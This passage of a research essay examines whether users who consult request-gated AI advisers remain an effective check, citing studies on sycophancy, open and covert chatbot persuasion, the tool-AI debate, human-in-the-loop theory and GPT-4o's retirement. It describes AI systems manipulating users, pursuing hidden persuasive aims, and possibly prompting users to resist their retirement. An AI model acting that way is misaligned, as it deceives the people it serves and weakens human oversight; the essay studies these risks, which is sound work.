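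Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three problems, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings differed by whether users recognised the harm. When people had adopted a false belief, ratings were still above average. When they had made a choice or value judgement that wasn't really their own, which they often said they regretted, ratings were well below average. A company can therefore use ratings to find harm that users have noticed, but it may mistake a conversation that deceived the user for a good one.

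This evidence is limited because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. Bad ratings also don't automatically lead to bad training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for being helpful, honest and harmless. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from as many as 32 did not much change how common such answers were. The scoring model had not learned to prefer disempowering answers, but it didn't help prevent them either.

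Experiments have produced mixed results on how agreement affects moral judgements. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a study in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One treated whatever they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other treated it as unreasonable and unacceptable. People who received approval were less willing to apologise or repair the relationship than people who were condemned, but this difference could have come from the approval, the criticism or both. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not increase how much they blamed the other person or make them worse at seeing that person's side.

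### Open and covert persuasion

The largest effects come from experiments with chatbots instructed to persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the policies and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

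The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems wrote. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers forced an AI to write at human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. If Ruth's adviser replied to a doubt with thirty figures, the number of figures might reassure her whether or not the figures were right.

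Persuasion also changed how much real money people gave away. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The charity experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's views permanently, though a person who consults the same adviser every week could hear the argument again before the effect wears off.

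All these people had agreed to a conversation on a topic that someone else chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose the topics. They built their own chatbot service and gave 3,160 US voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do this only when the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

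| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The one-point change in support isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. (The 21 points can't be compared directly with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. They show how many more people in every hundred took the chatbot's side on a proposal, not how far average agreement moved on a scale.)

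Covert persuasion failed partly because it seldom happened. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. This can't explain the whole difference between covert and open persuasion, because the estimated effect among people who received the message because of their assignment was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert remarks were also shorter, typically 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in open conversations.

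Timing probably accounts for some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, but a covert remark might have come weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the fading Hackenburg and colleagues found.

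These results give some support to the case for request-gated systems. The chatbot had eight weeks to pursue a hidden aim, and users hindered it simply by asking about other things. Ruth would be less protected because nearly everything she asks her adviser is about money. An adviser instructed to make her bolder could use almost any of her questions to do so.

A smaller experiment within the same project is closer to her situation. During the four weeks before the main trial, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. It was instructed to present social media favourably to some people and gave others a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. This effect was much larger than that of eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income, which suggests that choosing the topic gave people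 much of their protection. People in the DISARM trial were also strongly influenced when they asked for advice on the matter about which the chatbot had a hidden aim.

### Influence without an aim

The covert campaign had an aim but achieved almost nothing, while a month of ordinary personal conversations with ChatGPT raised the share of people who would take personal issues to an AI by nearly 12 percentage points. These outcomes are too different to tell which kind of influence is stronger, but they show that an aim is neither necessary nor sufficient for a noticeable effect.

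One reason may be that a chatbot can argue about basic income only when the conversation turns to that subject. But every conversation shows the user what it is like to talk to a chatbot, so it can affect her wish to have another. Neither a company's rules against hidden agendas nor an audit for slanted answers would prevent this.

"Without an aim" here means that the researchers didn't instruct the chatbot to produce the effect. Shi and colleagues used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's training of it may have included an incentive to influence users. Random assignment can show that conversations changed people, but not why the chatbot talked as it did. Other cases clearly involve no persuader. In the experiment on Newcomb's paradox, for example, people changed their choices because they thought an AI had already predicted what they would choose.

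The trials also don't show whether unintended influence does harm. People who come to prefer a chatbot for personal matters may have learned that it handles them well. Kirk and colleagues found no detectable benefit or harm to emotional or social health from using a warm chatbot for a month instead of a cold one. However, people could be happy and still have become worse at noticing when to stop, which matters for oversight.

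### Whether influenced users still stop

None of these trials measured whether earlier influence changed people's responsiveness, which is the difference between how often they stop when they have good reason to and how often they stop when they don't. Most trials paid people to keep talking, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost access at the end whether or not they wanted to stop. There is some indirect evidence.

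In Velez and colleagues' trial, people with the covert persuader had a reason to stop using it, and some seem to have sensed this. They were more likely than people with the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less inclined to continue using it, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. These differences are small, but they are in the direction we would expect if users' control over starting conversations worked as a check. People in the covert group still sent about as many messages as everyone else, but this is weak evidence that doubts don't lead people to stop, because the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content, which Ruth would have no particular reason to expect.

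The donors in Cheng and colleagues' study received a report on their own messages, which gave them a reason from outside the chatbot to reconsider how they used it. Afterwards, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would ask for fewer verdicts. One "felt a little gross" about how often they had asked what to do. So people who had used chatbots for years could still object to their own habits when shown evidence of them. But the researchers did not check whether anyone changed those habits.

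Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined suggest that intending to act independently may not be enough to stop users from relying on a chatbot. In one group with severe signs of dependence, users consulted the chatbot before almost every action and kept returning after saying they meant to act on their own. Of these findings, this one comes closest to showing users failing to stop. However, it comes from a language model's summary of many conversations, with no comparison group, and some of these users may have struggled to make decisions long before they used a chatbot.

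A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give people either a neutral financial adviser or one that flattered them, and let them use it for a month. Then, for half of each group, the adviser would start to misstate a fund's fee, which anyone could check against the fund's own page. People would receive the same payment whether or not they continued, and another source of advice would be one click away. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

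| Adviser during the month | Stopped, fee correct | Stopped, fee wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15% | 60% | 45 points |
| Flattering | 10% | 35% | 25 points |

Here a real fault would have made people 45 points more likely to stop without flattery, but only 25 points more likely with it. This would not have been clear from usage figures alone, because more people kept the flattering adviser when the fee was correct.

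## How much of the check survives

In the invented trial with the misstated fee, flattery weakened the check but did not remove it. Developers give up speed and revenue to keep a system request-gated, so it matters what the person making the request contributes to oversight, and how much of that she can still contribute after the system has influenced her.

### Explaining a plan is also an action

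Karnofsky's program finishes by reporting its best plan to the user. In his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky argued that this step is difficult. A chess computer that justified a move by showing its whole search would give the player billions of possible sequences to read. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. The program therefore has to give the user a shorter explanation, and it needs a standard for choosing one. Yudkowsky described this as selecting among "explanation-actions" by predicting what each would lead the user to believe.

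He took an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program answers that he will die soon whatever he does, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. He believes it and kills himself. The disease is gone and the cure cost nothing, so the answer fully meets his request. The program only answered a question, and the patient made the decision and carried it out himself.

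Other ways of scoring the explanation have their own problems. If it is scored only on whether its predictions are accurate, the program could still give this answer, because the patient does die soon. If it is scored only on how good the outcome is, the program could tell him something false that leads to a good outcome. If it is scored on how happy he is, Yudkowsky expected the program to end up persuading him to take drugs.

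Karnofsky replied in the comments that the program could display its plan by a fixed procedure that doesn't maximise anything, and that people could use equally fixed tools to check what the plan would do. They would study the output, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and then carry out the plans by other means. He pointed out that Google Maps already works this way, since it shows drivers a map instead of internal calculations they couldn't understand. A program like this would never compare replies by their effects on the patient, so nothing in its procedure would favour the fatal one.

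Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain the plans of a system that thinks very differently from people. Suppose a plan frees up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A program describing the plan may leave this effect out if it has no information that people value music, but it will never finish if it tries to list every effect, including changes to its own files. A useful summary therefore depends on some view of what the reader cares about.

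Both men seem to be right about different systems. With a fixed display, the program can't gain anything by its wording, but this works only for plans that people can read from the display, such as routes on a map. A tailored explanation can cover far more, but something has to choose it for its effect on the reader. Chatbots give tailored explanations, since the same trained model that produces Ruth's recommendation also writes the reasons for it.

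Yudkowsky concluded that anyone proposing such a system should understand "what exactly gets accomplished by having the plans routed through a human". He admitted he had not made much progress on a precise answer.

### Safer than an unrestricted system

One answer is that the person doesn't have to be a good check for the arrangement to be an improvement. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI*, went further and called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. He accepted that people would remain vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or could simply become dependent on the oracle, but thought developers could add many more precautions. (His later counterfactual oracle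 is one.)

One argument for this view is that limiting an unrestricted system to answering questions can only shorten the list of harms it could do. Before the restriction, the system could already do any harm that it can still do through its answers.

This holds if people would use the two systems in the same way, which they might not. Suppose each important question put to an oracle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to disaster, and the same task given to an unrestricted system has a 1 in 200 chance. The oracle is five times safer per use. But if people trust it enough to use it for ten important decisions when they would have used the unrestricted system for only one, the total risk is about 1% instead of 0.5%. These figures are invented, and the extra decisions might bring benefits too. The example shows only that a safer system can lead to more harm if its reputation for safety changes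 how people use it.

Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) answers a different worry, that oracles will lose out because more autonomous systems are worth more money. Byrnes argues that whatever safe system people build, someone will be able to build a more powerful and less safe one, so at some point society will have to agree to stop. He thinks oracles are a good place to stop because the rule would be simple. AGIs could do nothing except "output pixels onto a screen", and outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying that. He thinks a rule allowing agents with sufficiently low impact would be much harder to enforce, because nobody could say clearly how low is low enough.

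Byrnes also thought it would be harder for a rogue employee to turn an oracle into a freely acting agent than to delete the part of an agent that asks for permission, though he wasn't sure how much harder. He suggested that if an oracle wasn't capable enough, people could ask it how to build a better one. That suggestion relies heavily on the oracle's advice being good. If its answers had influenced its developers' judgement, they would be using that influenced judgement to design its successor.

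Byrnes offered all this with low confidence and assumed that the oracles would be honest and non-manipulative. In 2022 he added a note that the post had errors and did not reflect his current thinking. One reader had objected that keeping people technically in the loop may make little practical difference.

An auditor who inspects Ruth's adviser can confirm that it only displays text, as the rule requires. The inspection won't show whether Ruth still judges that text well, which is the subject of the objection. A bright-line rule can therefore guarantee only the benefits of having a person in the middle at all, however poor her judgement has become.

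### What an influenced user can still do

The most dependable of these benefits is delay. Software that traded on Ruth's behalf could move all her savings into a terrible investment in a second. An adviser has to wait for her to read the recommendation, log in to her account and confirm the purchase, which she may do only once a month. Even if she agrees with every word, a newspaper may report in the meantime that the fund is in trouble, or her sister may ask what she is buying.

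The delay protects each person more than it protects people as a group. If an adviser had two million clients and one bad recommendation led each of them to move $500 within a week, $1 billion would move that week, even though no client had acted quickly.

Ruth's requests also leave a record that other people can read. She may not notice how far her questions have drifted over a year, but someone who compared January's conversations with December's might. The people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues learned about their own habits in this way. A reviewer would need the answers and the trades as well as the requests, since Ruth may ask the same questions after she has stopped catching bad answers. The reviewer could also put her questions to a different adviser to see what she might otherwise have heard.

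Other people can also stop her before anything irreversible happens. Her bank can hold a suspicious payment, and a husband with a joint account can refuse to sign. If the adviser acted directly, the bank and the husband might learn of a mistake only afterwards.

Overruling works much better for mistakes than for changed goals. A bank can stop a payment to a fraudster without deciding what Ruth's goals should be, but it shouldn't stop a legal purchase because her risk tolerance has moved from 5 to 7. Anyone who objects to that change has to claim to know her real wishes better than she does. An influenced user is therefore worst at setting the direction, which is also the job that others find hardest to take over.

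She can still close the chat window, but she is a weaker judge of when to do so. A limit she set earlier may help. Suppose that before she first consulted the adviser, she wrote down that she would never hold more than 60% of her savings in stocks. If she starts at 40% and moves halfway to the adviser's 80% each time, she reaches 60% after one consultation and would break her limit at the next. The limit can help because she set it before the adviser influenced her, but for the same reason it would also stop her if she had since learned something true about stocks. She can also cross it out. If her sister had to approve any change, it would be harder for her to drop the limit for a bad reason, provided her sister doesn't use the same adviser.

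### Accepting, choosing and taking part

A person can have a place in a process and still have almost no effect on it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe how much a person contributes by borrowing from computability theory the idea of a machine that pauses to consult an outside source. Here the outside source is a human being. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers would leave different final results possible. The power to halt the machine doesn't count, because halting produces no result. This gives three kinds of involvement:

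| Kind of involvement | Real queries | Example with Ruth's adviser | Failures to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | She accepts or rejects one portfolio | Tiredness, too much trust in the machine, lack of courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | She picks one of five portfolios | Unclear or incomplete options, a single biased judgement |
| Involved interaction | More than one, often with no fixed limit | She discusses her goals, compares options and asks for changes | Biases that build up, a machine that adapts to her in unintended ways |

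Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible. Each question the machine asks reveals something about what it is doing, and a series of small questions is easier to answer than one large one. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million plans, far too many for anyone to choose from in a list.

Their example of trivial monitoring is the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in March 2018. Uber's test driver was supposed to take over if something went wrong, but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds. It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who was allegedly watching a phone, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, although Uber had a poor safety culture and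 its software couldn't recognise someone crossing outside a marked crossing.

Request-gating would remove part of this problem. The car kept moving when the driver did nothing, but Ruth's savings stay put unless she makes a request, so inattention alone can't cause a trade. A different failure is still possible, in which she pays attention, has plenty of time, and agrees to a trade.

A stronger form of involvement can also become a weaker one in practice. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, courts treated a process that formally included a human decision as one without meaningful human involvement. If Ruth always picks the first of the five portfolios on the adviser's list, she is effectively approving one option rather than choosing among them.

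The formal analysis allows Ruth to be wrong or inconsistent, but it assumes that the adviser's questions and answers don't change her. If that were true, more involvement would generally give her more control. But each exchange can change how she responds to the next, so the kind of involvement that gives her the most say also gives the adviser the most opportunities to influence her. Three consultations left her original allocation with a weight of only 12.5%. Each was still a real query, because a different decision by Ruth would have changed the result, so counting real queries wouldn't have revealed the problem.

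Chiodo and colleagues warn about biases that accumulate over many decisions, and about large numbers of small interactions that barely change the outcome. They also cite four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer must understand the system well enough, have the self-control to act on her judgement, have the power to intervene, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. Ruth keeps the power to intervene as long as the adviser is request-gated, but the adviser's answers can affect the other three conditions.

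Close involvement also makes it harder to tell who caused what. Ruth's contribution is clear if she approves a finished portfolio, but if she and the adviser develop it over forty messages, a reviewer can read every step and still not know which one mattered. Chiodo and colleagues think this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

### Bringing in other people

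If Ruth's own judgement has become less reliable, she could ask others to review the adviser's recommendations. Suppose that each reviewer notices a harmful recommendation only 20% of the time. If five reviewers judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 67%

Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of good recommendations, 23% of good recommendations will draw an objection from at least one of the five. The group is still much better at telling harmful recommendations from good ones. It objects to harmful recommendations 45 percentage points more often than to good ones, compared with 15 points for a single reviewer.

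All this depends on the reviewers missing different things. If the same adviser has taught all five what a sensible recommendation looks like, they may notice the same harms and miss the same harms. In the extreme case, the group catches 20%, exactly as many as one person. Intermediate cases are easy to calculate if, in a share ρ of cases, all the reviewers respond identically, and in the rest they respond independently. For n reviewers who each notice harm with probability p,

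P(at least one notices) = ρp + (1 − ρ)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

In this model, ρ is also the correlation between any two reviewers. With five reviewers who each notice 20% of harms, the results are:

| Correlation between reviewers | Chance that at least one notices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 32% |
| 1 | 20% |

The adviser could also make each reviewer less alert. If it halved each reviewer's chance of noticing and made their judgements identical, the five together would catch 10%.

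Adding reviewers doesn't help if they are all under the same influence. A hundred reviewers with identical blind spots would still catch 20%. But if four of the five had identical blind spots and the fifth had never used the adviser, the group would catch 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Ruth would gain more from one sister who reads the fund's own documents than from a club of investors who use the same chatbot.

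Independence is hard to judge from the outside. Two advisers with different names may run on the same underlying model. Reviewers who have never used either adviser will still share a blind spot if they all read a summary that one of them wrote, because they will all miss whatever it left out. Independent reviewers will also agree about an obvious harm, though, so agreement alone doesn't prove a shared blind spot. To tell these cases apart, someone could give the reviewers recommendations with known faults and see whether they all miss the same ones.

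Even a good reviewer needs some way to act. Ruth's sister can tell her that the adviser is wrong but can't switch it off, whereas the company that runs it can.

### Switching off GPT-4o

OpenAI has tried to withdraw a model that some of its users were attached to. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year when the company replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5.

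Protests began within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that "4o wasn't just a tool for me" and said it had helped them through anxiety and depression. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. He also called the sudden removal of models that people relied on in their work "a mistake", according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*.

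On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It added that newer models now offered more of those qualities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, the share was higher among those who could choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. OpenAI's *Model release notes* confirm that the company went ahead with the retirement this time.

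Attachment explains only part of the protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, while 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Someone whose business depends on a tool has good reason to complain when it is suddenly withdrawn. Many people also objected to having no choice, and Lai links this to the shift from individual complaints to a campaign about users' rights.

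A longer notice period didn't prevent a second protest. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity peaked around the final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said there was no equivalent replacement. Only about 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives. The posts came from 6,270 accounts that had joined a campaign, so we can't tell from them how typical users felt.

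Each user could stop asking GPT-4o questions, and OpenAI could stop offering it. People who were attached to the model didn't want to stop using it, and in August they got OpenAI to reverse its decision to withdraw it within about a day. In February OpenAI retired it despite their objections. So a developer can restore a check that influenced users no longer provide, but this case was easy because few people still used the model and OpenAI had an economic reason to concentrate on the models most people used. The retirement doesn't show that OpenAI would withdraw a popular and profitable model because it was harming its users' judgement.

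The retirement also did not switch the model off completely, because OpenAI left it available to software developers through its API. Fortune (2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate their GPT-4o using the API. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API a few days later, but an older version remained.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. That concern is reasonable, but users' protests over GPT-4o's retirement are not evidence that the model was trying to survive. People can become attached to a warm chatbot whether or not it has any aim for its own future, just as viewers campaign to save television programmes. Evidence of such an aim would have to come from the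 model's behaviour. For example, researchers could test whether the model urged users to protest when it learned that it would be retired, but not when it learned that another model would be, and whether it changed its approach when that failed.

When people become attached to a model, it is harder to withdraw, even if the model isn't trying to avoid withdrawal, and its traits can carry over into later models. OpenAI said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. Those models also came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so users who distrust a friendly manner can turn it down, but users who have grown attached to it have little reason to do so.
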